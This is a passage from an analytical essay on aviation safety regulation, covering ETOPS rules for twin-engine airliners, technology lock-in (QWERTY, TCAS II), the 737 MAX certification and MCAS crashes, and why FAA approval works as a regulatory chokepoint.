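Several such failures had already happened. In July 1983 an Air Canada 767 ran out of fuel because of a unit conversion error, and its captain, an experienced glider pilot, landed it without power at a former air base. In 1999 a Malaysia Airlines 777 lost oil from both engines hours into a flight. In 2001 an Air Transat A330 leaked fuel over the Atlantic until both engines stopped, and its crew glided to the Azores. Taylor argued after the Air Canada incident that an aircraft without fuel loses all its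 engines, however many it has. That is a good reason not to treat a third engine as a solution, but it does not make a shared failure any less likely on a twin.

### Keeping one mistake off two engines

In the first months of ETOPS, crews had to shut down engines three times because maintenance problems had caused oil loss. In one case, mechanics had not tightened a part on a gearbox.

Chiles (2007), who managed technical operations for a private-jet program, describes the main safeguard against making such a mistake twice on one aircraft. The same technician may not perform the same task on both engines, or on both copies of another critical system. A technician who misunderstands a procedure can still repeat the mistake on other aircraft, but not on the second engine of the same one. The airline must also verify that any repair to an important system worked.

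Airlines have to monitor oil consumption and engine condition, and mechanics check the aircraft before each ETOPS flight. Before 1992, Pan Am's maintenance routine for its A310s included connecting a laptop to the engines and comparing the readings with earlier ones for signs of trouble. These checks can catch a deteriorating engine before it has to be shut down, and some airlines adopted them for other aircraft too. United used ETOPS methods on its 747s and had far fewer engine shutdowns.

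The shutdown rate is an imperfect measure. Defense Daily pointed out that a pilot who reduces a troubled engine to idle instead of stopping it avoids adding to the count. That can be the right decision, since an idling engine still supplies some power, but it could also damage the engine further. The rate is also erratic for small fleets. The FAA gives the example of an airline with ten twins that each fly ten hours a day, or 73,000 engine hours a year. One shutdown would raise its rate for the year to 0.014, above a limit of 0.01. The agency therefore does not withdraw an airline's approval because of the rate alone. It first investigates whether the shutdowns have a common cause or reveal a problem in the airline's procedures.

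### Approval before the first passenger flight

Boeing launched the 777 in 1990 as a two-engine aircraft that could fly 7,500 nautical miles. Under the existing conditions, an airline would have had to wait two years for 180-minute approval for the 777. The same airline could fly a three-engine MD-11 or four-engine Airbus A340 across the Pacific as soon as the aircraft was delivered. Boeing asked the FAA to approve the 777 for 180 minutes from its first day in service.

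A manufacturer cannot show statistically that an aircraft with no service record meets a limit of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours. By 1995, 777s had flown about 3,000 hours in testing, or 6,000 engine hours. Even engines with ten times the permitted shutdown rate would have had a 30 percent chance of completing those hours without a shutdown. To be 95 percent confident of meeting the limit, Boeing would have needed about 150,000 engine hours without a shutdown.

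The FAA instead looked at how Boeing designed and tested the aircraft. Its special conditions, adopted in June 1994, had five parts:

- Boeing had to design the engines and related systems to avoid shutdowns, and not merely to survive them.
- It had to show that the 777 would not repeat faults that had caused shutdowns or diversions on earlier aircraft.
- It had to test those solutions, including through 3,000 simulated flights on an engine and 1,000 flights on an aircraft.
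- Failures in testing had to be no more frequent or serious than the FAA would expect from aircraft already approved for 180 minutes.
- Boeing had to track every relevant problem and fix it before approval, and to keep reporting problems afterward.

The argument for this approach was that new aircraft are usually unreliable because of basic flaws in design or manufacturing, which thorough testing can find. The FAA's working group noted that aircraft with fewer design problems in testing had generally had fewer in service. The method also depends heavily on what a company has learned from its own earlier failures, so the working group's proposal excluded companies that had never built an airliner.

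The Airbus A320 helped persuade the FAA that new aircraft needed time to mature. After four months in service, its engines had a shutdown rate of 0.14 per 1,000 engine hours, and the rate took 16 months to reach an acceptable level. But the engines had shut down only twice in the first two years. The early rate was high because the fleet was small, and a single shutdown in about 7,000 engine hours would have produced a rate of 0.14.

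Pilots were more doubtful. Bob Reich of the Air Line Pilots Association called Boeing's plan "a pure marketing ploy", although he later wrote that the more thorough certification would make the 777 a far better product. Boeing built a $370 million laboratory to test the aircraft's systems together. During flight tests, the 777 flew eight three-hour diversions on one engine, as many diversion hours as the whole 767 fleet had flown in its first five years of ETOPS.

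The FAA approved the 777 for 180 minutes in May 1995, and United began passenger flights in June. To reassure its pilots, United kept to 120 minutes for the first few months.

Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities, which coordinated national regulators, at first allowed flights only up to 120 minutes from a diversion airport. According to DeSantis, they wanted 20,000 hours of experience with the Pratt & Whitney and Rolls-Royce engines before allowing 180 minutes, and 50,000 hours with General Electric's, which was a new design. Air & Space describes the condition as a one-year trial. A European airline and an American one could therefore buy the same aircraft but be allowed to fly it on different routes.

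On March 17, 2003, United Flight 842, a 777 flying from Auckland to Los Angeles, had a problem that ETOPS was meant to handle. About three hours from Honolulu, the oil in one engine ran low and began to overheat. The crew shut the engine down and flew to Kona, Hawaii, against headwinds. They landed safely after 177 minutes on one engine, then the longest such diversion by a passenger flight. Investigators traced the problem to a failed bearing. The flight showed that the aircraft could do what its approval assumed, though a single success is little evidence of how often a second engine would fail.

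### Boeing, Airbus and the extra 27 minutes

Manufacturers' positions on ETOPS tended to match what they were selling. In 1984 McDonnell Douglas, which had no long-range two-engine airliner, warned that ETOPS was a "totally new risk". Airbus defended longer flights by twins in 1983, when it wanted airlines to use its A300s over oceans. In the early 1990s it opposed early approval for the 777, which would compete with its four-engine A340.

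The next dispute was over an increase from 180 to 207 minutes. Airlines sometimes had to cancel or reroute flights across the North Pacific because bad weather had closed an airport they were relying on. DeSantis reports that Boeing and Airbus jointly asked regulators for more flexibility in 1996, but Airbus opposed the increase by the time the FAA approved it in March 2000. AVweb's *ETOPS Mania*, an opinion article from about that time, lists the Air Line Pilots Association among Boeing's supporters and another pilots' union, the Allied Pilots Association, among the opponents.

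Boeing's side argued that a twin is less likely to need a diversion because it has fewer engines to fail. At 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours, the chance of at least one shutdown on a ten-hour flight is about 4 in 10,000 for a twin and 8 in 10,000 for a four-engine aircraft. Airbus's side replied that a four-engine aircraft still has three engines after the first failure, while a twin has one. Both points are correct, but the second matters more for safety, since a diversion is mostly an inconvenience if the aircraft reaches an airport.

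Opponents also mentioned volcanic ash. A Boeing 747 flew into an ash cloud near Anchorage in 1989 and lost all four engines before the crew restarted them. Extra engines could help if ash stopped only some of them, but this incident is better evidence that they do not protect against something that affects every engine at once.

AVweb noted that a longer limit could also save Boeing the cost of subsidizing the airport on Midway Island, which any long-range aircraft could use in an emergency. Boeing denied that it would use the 207-minute approval to justify closing such airports.

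Airbus's side had a stronger complaint about procedure, because the FAA had been extending ETOPS through circulars and policy letters without the public process required for a new regulation. The agency limited the 207-minute approval to North Pacific flights on days when weather or airport conditions ruled out a 180-minute route. In June 2000 it asked its advisory committee to write permanent rules.

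### The 2007 rule

The working group had more than 50 members, including manufacturers, airlines, pilots' unions and representatives of accident victims' families. It concluded that once the engine shutdown rate fell to 0.01 per 1,000 hours, the risk of both engines failing independently should no longer limit how far a twin could fly. Other problems then mattered more. According to Defense Daily's account of the group's report, about half of all diversions had nontechnical causes, such as a passenger falling ill, and only about a quarter resulted from engine trouble.

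If most diversions have nothing to do with engines, there is less reason to apply all the rules only to twins. EASA, Europe's aviation safety agency, separates out systems whose backups depend on the number of engines, such as electrical and hydraulic power. These are the systems that worried Helms. A fire or a loss of cabin pressure can endanger an aircraft with any number of engines.

The FAA's rule, which took effect in February 2007, put ETOPS into the regulations and let two-engine airliners fly more than 180 minutes from an airport where the route required it. It also applied ETOPS, which now stood for "extended operations", to passenger airliners with three or four engines when they flew beyond 180 minutes.

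Airlines and manufacturers of aircraft with more than two engines objected that these aircraft had flown safely for 35 years without such rules. The FAA replied that airlines were flying more often over the poles and other remote areas, while the military had abandoned some of the airports they might need, such as the one on Wake Island. It also cited a Boeing study of a four-engine aircraft losing cabin pressure on a 16-hour flight. The aircraft would have to descend to 10,000 feet, where it would burn fuel faster. If it lost pressure during a period of about five hours in the middle of the flight, it would not have enough fuel to reach either its destination or its starting point. Boeing had a commercial interest in tighter rules for four-engine aircraft, but the problem it described was real. Existing rules required aircraft to carry oxygen for such an emergency, but not enough fuel to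 reach another airport.

The FAA made several concessions. It exempted cargo aircraft with more than two engines from most of the rule and did not require ETOPS maintenance programs for passenger aircraft with more than two. Aircraft of existing three- and four-engine models did not need the new design approval if the manufacturer built them within eight years. Airlines had six years to improve their cargo fire suppression. The FAA estimated the rule's total cost at $20.9 million over 16 years.

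Because of incidents like those involving Air Canada and Air Transat, the rule also required a warning, early enough to divert, when an aircraft no longer had enough fuel to reach its destination. AeroSavvy (2015) notes that for flights beyond 180 minutes, airlines must allow for wind and temperature when calculating how long fire suppression and other time-limited systems need to last.

### Beyond 180 minutes

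The table shows the main stages and what the calculation for a ten-hour flight gives at each limit, assuming independent failures.

| Stage | Longest diversion | Maximum shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours | Record needed for the aircraft | Record needed for the airline | Calculated loss of both engines, per 100 million flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 120 minutes | 0.05 | Normally 250,000 engine hours | 12 months with the same aircraft and engine | 10 |
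| 1988 | 180 minutes | 0.02 | Normally 250,000 engine hours, and a year at 120 minutes | 12 months at 120 minutes | 2.4 |
| 1995, Boeing 777 | 180 minutes | 0.02 as the target | Special design and test program | Approved plan in place of prior service | 2.4 |
| 2000, North Pacific | 207 minutes | 0.02 | 180-minute approval and extra equipment | 180-minute approval | 2.8 |
| 2007 | 240 minutes | 0.01 | Service record, early testing or both | 180-minute approval | 0.8 |
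| 2007, specific routes | Over 240 minutes | 0.01 | Service record, early testing or both | 24 months at 180 minutes or more, including 12 at 240 | 1.2 at 370 minutes |

The Airbus A330 received the first 240-minute approval in 2009, and the FAA approved some versions of the 777 for 330 minutes in 2011. Air New Zealand used that limit in 2015 to fly between Auckland and Buenos Aires. The Boeing 747-8 became the first four-engine airliner with a 330-minute approval in February 2015, the same month the exemption for newly built aircraft ended.

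In October 2014, before the Airbus A350 had carried passengers, European regulators approved the twin-engine aircraft to fly up to 370 minutes from an airport, measured at its speed on one engine. Nineteen years earlier, their predecessors had limited the new 777 to 120 minutes. An aircraft that flies at 400 knots on one engine can cover almost 2,500 nautical miles in 370 minutes, enough to reach an airport from nearly anywhere on Earth. According to the table, such an aircraft has half the risk of losing both engines to unrelated failures as one that just meets the 1988 standard, even though its diversion is twice as long.

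### The safety record

DeSantis wrote in 2013 that no airliner on an ETOPS flight had been lost to a danger that ETOPS was meant to address. This claim excludes some accidents. An Air France A330 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its speed sensors failed and its pilots made errors, but neither engine had failed. In 2008, ice blocked the flow of fuel to both engines of a British Airways 777 as it approached London. It landed short of the runway, and everyone survived. DeSantis excludes the 777 accident because it happened during landing. That is reasonable for judging the diversion limits, but the accident still shows that one cause can affect both engines after a long flight.

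Engine reliability improved under ETOPS. Before 1985 the FAA had considered 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours the best the industry could achieve, and by 2007 the rate was 0.01 or lower. The FAA credits design changes and maintenance that manufacturers introduced to keep their fleets within the limits. ETOPS was probably not the only cause, because airlines also had a financial reason to want these improvements. Attendees at a 1991 seminar estimated the average cost of a shutdown at $850,000.

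The absence of losses is weaker evidence about independent engine failures than it might seem. Airlines were making about 1,000 ETOPS flights a day by 2004. If each flight lasted ten hours and carried the 1988 risk of 2.4 in 100 million, both engines would be expected to fail independently on the same flight about once in 114 years. If one shutdown in 1,000 had a cause that stopped both engines, a double failure would happen about every seven years. The record therefore mainly reflects how well airlines prevent and survive double failures with a shared cause. The Air Transat crew survived one because they were close enough to glide to an island.

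## When a rule locks in a design

After the FAA relaxed the sixty-minute rule, two-engine airliners took over most ocean routes, and the larger three- and four-engine models gradually went out of production. By contrast, airlines still use TCAS II for collision avoidance, almost 40 years after Congress named it in a statute. It may have lasted because it is still the best choice, or because replacing it would cost too much even though engineers now know how to build something better. Economists call the second case lock-in, and they disagree about how often it happens.

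### The keyboard argument

The standard example is the typewriter. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the QWERTY layout to an 1870s machine whose typebars jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession. Rearranging the keys reduced the jams. Other companies soon found mechanisms that avoided the problem, and at the start of the 1880s there were probably only about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. But touch typing arrived late in that decade and used QWERTY from the beginning. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had it, which gave offices a reason to keep buying it.

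David identified three conditions that produced this result. The parts of the system had to match, the system became cheaper to use as more people adopted it, and people could not easily recover what they had invested in learning it. TCAS II meets similar conditions. Its units have to coordinate, it gives more protection when more aircraft carry altitude-reporting transponders, and airlines have already paid for the equipment and training.

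Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, showed how chance could decide the winner. In Arthur's model, buyers arrive in random order and choose permanently between technologies A and B. Some naturally prefer A and others prefer B, but each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. Suppose a buyer would value A at *a* and B at *b* if nobody had adopted either, and each earlier adoption adds *r*. A buyer who starts out preferring A will choose B anyway when

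$$n_B - n_A > \frac{a-b}{r}$$

where *n* is the number of earlier adopters of each. If A starts 6 points ahead and each adoption adds 0.2, B needs a lead of more than 30 adopters. An early run of buyers who like B can produce that lead by luck, and from then on everyone chooses B. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, concluded that the winner need not be the more efficient technology, and that ordinary taxes or subsidies may not dislodge it.

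Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, doubt that this happens often in real markets. They discuss Arthur's example of two technologies, in which A is worth 10 to its first buyer and 20 after 100 adoptions, while B is worth 4 at first and 34 after 100. Each buyer in turn chooses A, although a large group would do better with B. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that whoever owns B could profit by paying early buyers to choose it. On Arthur's numbers, the owner would need to pay the first buyer 6 and each later one slightly less, for a total of 63 over the first twenty buyers. The twenty-first would choose B without a subsidy.

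They also dispute the facts about keyboards. David cited Navy experiments in which retraining typists on the Dvorak layout paid for itself within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis found that August Dvorak had supervised the Navy study, which they considered rigged, and that other studies showed little or no advantage for his layout. Kay argues in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY* that QWERTY was an efficient solution to the problems of its time. David answered the skeptics in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (1999), but the keyboard is now weak evidence for a general theory.

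The most useful part of the criticism is in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, where Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three situations, only the last of which involves an avoidable mistake. An early choice can persist harmlessly because the alternatives were no better. It can turn out badly in a way nobody could have known at the time. Or people can keep an inferior choice even though they know of a feasible change that would be worth its cost.

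ACAS X performs better than TCAS II in simulation, but the improvement may not justify removing working TCAS II units from thousands of airliners. A newly built airliner needs a collision-avoidance unit anyway, so its buyer would pay only the difference in price between the two systems, plus the cost of approving the installation. The case for requiring ACAS Xa is therefore much stronger for new aircraft, including new copies of old designs.

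The argument about subsidies also fails when the law requires a particular design. Even if a company had given away a rival collision-avoidance system in 1990, airlines would still have had to install TCAS II. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that lock-in is harder to rule out in law than in markets, because the law has no full equivalent of the entrepreneur who gets rich by selling a better solution.

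### How rules hold designs in place

A legislature can require a specific design by name, as Congress did in 1987. If engineers later invent something better, nobody can use it to meet the requirement until the legislature changes the law or a regulator accepts the new system as equivalent.

A rule can also fix an interface, the part of a system that all its users have to share. An entry on the economic history site EH.net, also called *Path Dependence*, gives the example of railway gauge. New railways nearly always adopted the gauge of the lines they connected with, even when their engineers preferred another, and existing railways were reluctant to convert unless their neighbors did too. The messages that TCAS units exchange to coordinate their maneuvers are hard to change for the same reason. But a fixed interface can leave a lot of freedom elsewhere. The designers of ACAS X replaced the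 whole method of choosing an advisory and still made the new system able to coordinate with TCAS II.

The sixty-minute rule worked by closing a market, which gives manufacturers a reason to avoid a design without prohibiting it.

Finally, a regulator can make it cheaper to modify an old design than to start a new one. Safety standards usually become stricter over time, and applying every new standard to every existing design would be very expensive. Regulators therefore let existing designs, and to some extent their derivatives, keep to older standards. This practice, known as grandfathering, gives an old design a cost advantage unrelated to its quality.

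### Why four-engine airliners disappeared

Four-engine airliners declined once ETOPS allowed twins to replace them, as expected if the sixty-minute rule had been the main reason they stayed in production. But the dates suggest that other causes mattered at least as much.

| Airliner | Engines | Entered service | Program ended | Number built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 747 | 4 | 1970 | 2023 | 1,574 |
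| Airbus A340 | 4 | 1993 | 2011 | 377 |
| Airbus A380 | 4 | 2007 | 2021 | 251 |
| Airbus A330 | 2 | 1994 | Still in production | More than 1,500 |
| Boeing 777 | 2 | 1995 | Still in production | More than 1,700 |

The rule influenced the A340 most. Airbus developed it alongside the A330, using much the same wing and fuselage. Adam Brown, an Airbus vice president, recalled that North American airlines wanted two engines, Asian airlines wanted four and European airlines were split. ETOPS did not yet exist, and most potential customers preferred four engines, partly because a four-engine aircraft could fly anywhere, even though it could cost more to operate. When Airbus launched both aircraft in 1987, the limit for twins was 120 minutes.

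Engine power also limited large twins. Each engine on an early A340 produced up to 34,000 pounds of thrust, so an aircraft that lost one on takeoff still had 102,000 pounds. A twin of similar weight would have needed close to that from its one remaining engine. In early 1993, the largest engines in airline service produced little more than 60,000 pounds. The long-range 777-200ER entered service in 1997 with engines of about 90,000 pounds and removed the A340's advantage in range. The FAA had allowed 180-minute diversions since 1988, so for much of the time between 1988 and 1997, the available engines limited large twins, not the rule.

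Once twin-engine airliners could do the same job as those with three or four engines, they were usually cheaper to run. Engines account for roughly half of an airliner's maintenance costs, and four small engines burn more fuel than two large ones. Airlines ordered 570 of the early versions of the 777, compared with 246 of the early A340s and 200 of the three-engine MD-11.

The 747 and A380 had a different problem, which was their size. The St. Louis to Paris costs from DeSantis work out at $151 per passenger for a full 747 and $158 for a full 767. The 747 was therefore about 4 percent cheaper per passenger, despite having twice as many engines. But the airline had to fill it, and each flight cost $26,000 more. If *N* people want to fly, and *N* is between the 767's 190 seats and the 747's 370, the 747 earns more than the 767 only when

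$$(N-190) \times \text{fare} > \$26{,}000$$

At an average fare of $300, a 747 with 200 passengers would make a profit of $4,000, while a full 767 would make $27,000. The 747 needs at least 277 passengers to make more than the full 767. These figures show how much an airline could gain from permission to cross the ocean in a smaller aircraft. They do not measure the cost of two extra engines, because the aircraft are so different in size.

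ETOPS gave airlines that permission, and they used it to fly directly between cities that could not fill a 747, which reduced the need to gather passengers at a few large airports. Airbus nevertheless launched the A380, which typically had 575 seats, twelve years after the 180-minute limit took effect. Airbus had forecast 1,200 sales over two decades. The largest 777s grew to almost 400 seats. Boeing delivered its last 747 to a passenger airline in 2017 but sold freighters for several more years because cargo airlines still wanted its capacity and nose door.

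ETOPS was therefore necessary for this change but not sufficient. American airlines needed it to replace their 747s with 777s across the Pacific, but the 777 would not have existed without more powerful engines.

The sixty-minute rule delayed US airlines' twin-engine flights across the North Atlantic by about nine years. Foreign airlines were flying A300s there in 1976, but TWA did not begin its 767 flights under ETOPS until 1985. The FAA used the last part of that delay to obtain better generators and fire suppression. The rule did not create lasting lock-in in David's sense, because an airline could buy a twin without waiting for other airlines to do so, and airlines switched when the FAA opened the routes. By contrast, if Congress repealed the TCAS II mandate, most airlines would probably keep the equipment because other aircraft would still carry it.

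### The 737 MAX

The FAA approved the first Boeing 737 in 1967. Every later version, including the MAX, has been an amendment to the same type certificate.

Under Part 21, a manufacturer that changes an approved design must generally meet the standards in force when it applies for the change. It can keep to older standards if the change is not significant, for parts of the aircraft that the change does not affect, or where the newer standard would add little safety or be impractical to meet. The FAA adopted this version of the rule in 2000, after manufacturers had built heavily altered derivatives to very old standards. A manufacturer needs a new type certificate only if the change is so extensive that the FAA would have to re-examine substantially the whole aircraft.

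Boeing applied for approval of the MAX in 2012 and had to meet most of the standards of that time, so the aircraft was more than a 1967 design with new engines. There were exceptions for features carried over from earlier 737s, including the system that alerts the crew to problems.

Pilots' qualifications gave Boeing another reason to keep the design similar. An airline pilot needs a type rating, a qualification for a particular type of aircraft. The FAA let 737 pilots fly the MAX on their existing rating after a short computer course. Congressional investigators later found that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. David had described how typewriter manufacturers similarly found it profitable "to adapt machines to the habits of men".

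The old airframe made this difficult. Wider engine fans save fuel, but the 737 sits close to the ground. Airbus could fit a 78-inch fan on its competing A320neo, while Boeing was limited to 69 inches and had to mount the engines further forward and higher. In that position the engine housings generated extra lift when the nose was high, which made the controls feel lighter than the FAA's standards allowed, so Boeing added flight-control software called MCAS that moved part of the tail to push the nose down.

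MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings caused it to push the nose down repeatedly, and two aircraft crashed. The accidents killed 346 people, according to *US FAA to review Boeing cockpit alerting system for MAX 10* in Air Freight News.

Boeing needed MCAS because it kept the old airframe, and it wanted pilots to notice little difference partly because a shared type rating was valuable. Neither fact explains why MCAS relied on a single sensor. The aircraft already had two, and the revised software compares them. Boeing could have made the same mistake on an entirely new airliner. Although the type certificate was old, the FAA's rules still required Boeing to analyze the effects of an MCAS failure. Boeing underestimated the danger, and the FAA, which had delegated much of the checking to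 Boeing, did not catch the error.

### The crew-alerting deadline

In December 2020 Congress tried to end the exception for crew alerting. After two years, the FAA would no longer be able to approve an airliner unless its alerting system distinguished levels of urgency and helped the crew decide what to deal with first. Boeing did not finish certifying the MAX 7 and MAX 10 in time. It argued that giving these two a different system from the MAX 8 and MAX 9 would create a new risk for pilots who switched between the two systems.

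Congress waived the deadline in December 2022 and required two improvements instead. One is an additional, calculated estimate of the wing's angle to the air, which helps the aircraft detect a faulty sensor. The other is a way for pilots to silence stall and overspeed warnings. Starting one year after the FAA approves the MAX 10, it may not issue an original airworthiness certificate for any MAX without these improvements or their equivalents (FAA notice, Federal Register, 2025). Airlines have three years from the same approval to modify their existing aircraft.

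The revised law covers more aircraft than the original deadline, which would have applied only to models the FAA had not yet approved, but it requires less of each one. Whether it is safer overall depends on how much a complete modern alerting system would have helped. The two improvements address the false sensor reading and the persistent, misleading stall warning that the crews faced in both accidents.

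The FAA approved the MAX 7 on August 3, 2026, after what it called "almost a decade of extensive review" (FAA, 2026). It approved the larger MAX 10 on October 20, after nearly 1,000 test flights (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). That approval means new MAX aircraft must have the improvements from October 2027, and existing ones by October 2029. Boeing should begin delivering the MAX 10 in 2027 (Vasile, 2026, *FAA Certifies 737 MAX 10*).

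Modifying an old design still took a long time. Boeing launched the MAX 10 in 2017, and approval took more than nine years. Boeing launched the entirely new 777 in 1990 and put it into service in 1995. The comparison is a little unfair because the crashes, the grounding and closer scrutiny delayed the MAX 10, but some of those delays also resulted from the decision to keep the 737.

It is harder to tell whether airlines are locked in to the 737. Semafor's *Boeing earns FAA certification for 737 Max 7* quotes the Financial Times' view that the A320 is a "generation ahead of the 737 in design terms". Yet Ryan reports 1,555 orders for the MAX 10 from more than 30 customers. An airline with thousands of 737 pilots might reasonably order more 737s even if it would choose the A320 when starting from scratch. But Airbus also has a long backlog, so some airlines may order 737s to get aircraft sooner.

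### Rewriting the code for small airplanes

The FAA and Congress concluded that the design standards for small airplanes were delaying safety improvements. These standards, known as Part 23, cover airplanes with up to 19 passenger seats and a takeoff weight of up to 19,000 pounds. The FAA published a rewrite in December 2016, three years after Congress ordered it, and the new standards took effect in August 2017.

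The old code generally required a single-engine airplane to recover from a one-turn spin within one additional turn. But many fatal spins start too close to the ground for any recovery. An airplane that resists entering a spin could prevent more deaths, yet its manufacturer still had to pass the recovery test or persuade the FAA to accept something equivalent. In 1998, Cirrus persuaded the FAA to accept a parachute that could lower the whole airplane. The new code instead requires that a single-engine airplane not approved for aerobatics must not tend to depart from controlled flight inadvertently.

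This is a performance standard, and it does not specify which tests to run. Industry committees now write much of that detail into their own standards, which the FAA reviews and can accept as a way of complying. Many manufacturers therefore still follow detailed instructions. The advantage is that a committee can revise those instructions without waiting for the FAA to amend a regulation, and a manufacturer with an unusual design can propose its own method.

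The harm done by the old code is hard to measure. Congress noted that the average small airplane was 40 years old, but high prices, manufacturers' liability costs and the durability of old airplanes could also explain why owners kept them. The new code's effect will take a long time to appear in accident statistics. If airplanes designed under it replaced 1 percent of the fleet each year, about 90 percent of the fleet would still have older designs after a decade.

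The same approach would be less useful for collision avoidance. A manufacturer can prevent spins in its own way without affecting anyone else's airplane, but its collision-avoidance units have to coordinate with everyone else's.

### The case for stable rules

A manufacturer spends billions of dollars on an airliner before it sells one. If the standards could change at any time during development, it might have to redesign parts it had already tested. So the FAA holds an airliner to the standards in force on the day the manufacturer applied for certification, for up to five years.

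Older designs also have a service record, which can reveal their faults. Airlines had flown TCAS II for years before its problem with reversing advisories became clear and engineers could correct it. A replacement may be better on average and still have faults that nobody has found. Similarity between aircraft also has safety benefits, since pilots who move between them are less likely to confuse their procedures.

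Grandfathering can even speed up improvements. Suppose a manufacturer could add a better warning system to an old model for $30 million and expects to gain $50 million from it. If any change required the manufacturer to bring the rest of the aircraft up to current standards for another $100 million, it would keep the old system. A strict rule meant to modernize old designs could therefore discourage manufacturers from improving them.

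These are good arguments for giving manufacturers time, but they do not justify an indefinite exemption. The 2007 ETOPS rule exempted existing three- and four-engine models for eight years, and the exemption ended on schedule. For the MAX, Congress tied the deadline to the approval of the MAX 10 rather than to a calendar date. Each delay in approving that model also delayed the improvements to aircraft already carrying passengers. Airlines now have until October 2029 to finish the improvements, eleven years after the first crash.

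## Why an aviation regulator's refusal is hard to evade

Boeing could not deliver the 737 MAX 10 to airlines until the FAA approved the design in October 2026. An approval like this is a chokepoint, a step that every maker or user must pass, where a regulator can inspect and refuse. A legal duty alone does not create a chokepoint. Drivers have to obey the speed limit, for example, but nobody inspects them before each trip, so the police can catch only some speeders, after they have broken the law.

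Six conditions make aviation's chokepoint effective, though it meets some of them much better than others.

### 1. Few makers and a visible product

Airliner makers are easy for a regulator to identify, because developing an airliner costs billions of dollars and few companies try. With so few to oversee, the FAA can run an office that deals only with Boeing, and it keeps safety inspectors at Boeing's factories. Airlines can't hide their aircraft either, because they have to register each one, mark it with its registration and bring it to airports. Most aircraft in busy airspace also broadcast their positions, apart from exempt military flights.

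Software is much harder to see than an aircraft. Airlines flew the 737 MAX for more than a year before most of its pilots learned that it contained MCAS, the software involved in both crashes. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) found that Boeing had concealed its existence from pilots. The FAA could have located every MAX in the world without learning how MCAS worked.

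### 2. Permission at several successive steps

The FAA approves the design, the factory and each finished aircraft, and the airline needs its own permission to operate. If the FAA misses a problem at one step, or learns something new, it can still stop the aircraft at a later one. In November 2026, a month after the FAA approved the MAX 10, Boeing's new 737 assembly line still had to complete an FAA audit before it could start deliveries (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*).

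These checks are not independent. The later ones mostly establish whether an aircraft matches the approved design, so they are unlikely to catch a mistake in the design itself. If four checks were independent and each missed half of all faults, together they would miss only one in 16.

They can also miss that an aircraft differs from its approved design. The FAA had certified the MAX with an alert to tell pilots when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that the alert did not work on the vast majority of the fleet, and that Boeing kept delivering aircraft after learning this. A faulty angle-of-attack sensor set off MCAS in both crashes.

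### 3. A test that is hard to game

Many of the standards for an airliner concern its physical performance, which the FAA can measure. For example, an airliner must be able to climb with one engine stopped, and a manufacturer cannot change the result of that test with a persuasive report. This requirement was one of several reasons Boeing gave the 727 three engines, a compromise between airlines that wanted two and airlines that wanted four.

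Tests are easier to game when they depend on the manufacturer's assumptions. Federal guidelines were based on the assumption that a pilot would respond within four seconds if MCAS activated by mistake. In a Boeing simulator, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not tell the FAA, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure acknowledged that no rule required the company to.

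A manufacturer can also influence which tests it faces. In 2013 Boeing staff decided not to emphasize that MCAS was a new function, because they feared that doing so would lead to more certification work and pilot training.

Boeing and the FAA suggested that the MAX's certification complied with the regulations. If they were right, the problem was more serious than a broken rule, because better enforcement of the same rules would not have kept the aircraft out of service.

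### 4. A refusal that costs the maker its market

A fine can be too small to change a large company's behavior. Under a settlement that took effect in 2016, Boeing paid $12 million to resolve 13 FAA enforcement investigations, and it could owe another $24 million if it broke the terms. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure compared this with Boeing's gross profits of more than $80 billion from 2010 to 2015. The initial payment was about 0.015 percent of those profits.

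A limit on sales costs a manufacturer far more. After a panel flew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in January 2024, the FAA limited how many MAX aircraft Boeing could build. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that the limit rose from 38 a month to 47 by the summer of 2026, which allows 108 more aircraft a year. At an assumed $50 million each, these could bring Boeing an extra $5.4 billion in annual revenue, or 450 times the 2016 payment. Boeing therefore had a strong reason to satisfy the FAA about its production quality.

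Regulators and legislators may be reluctant to use such a powerful penalty, because airlines need the aircraft and the manufacturer's workers and suppliers need the business. In 2022, Congress waived the crew-alerting deadline that threatened the MAX 7 and MAX 10. A production limit is probably easier to sustain than a complete ban, since the company can keep operating while it fixes the problem.

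### 5. No profitable escape abroad

If the FAA refused to approve an airliner, the manufacturer could try to get it approved in a more lenient country and sell it to airlines there, which would fly it to the United States. Three sets of rules make this difficult: an international treaty, American equipment requirements for foreign airlines, and the FAA's ratings of other governments.

The Chicago Convention, signed in 1944, generally requires countries to accept each other's airworthiness certificates. Without this rule, an airliner might need a separate certificate for every country on its route. But Article 33, quoted in South Africa's *Enhancing Regulatory Capacity Through Recognition of Equivalence*, requires this only if the country that issued the certificate applied requirements at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards.

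Some certificates carry a note that the aircraft falls short of an international standard. Under Article 40, reprinted in *Chicago Conference* (2013), such an aircraft needs permission from each country it enters, and other countries may refuse to let anyone register or use it there.

The recognition rule also does not give a manufacturer automatic access to American buyers. An American airline cannot register a foreign-built airliner in the United States until the design has an FAA type certificate. The FAA often relies on the foreign regulator's work, but it can ask questions and refuse to issue the certificate.

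The United States can require equipment on visiting aircraft even when another country has certified the aircraft. Part 129 of the American regulations covers foreign airlines that fly to the United States. In 1989 the FAA amended Part 129 to extend the TCAS II mandate to these airlines, despite objections that no international standard existed yet.

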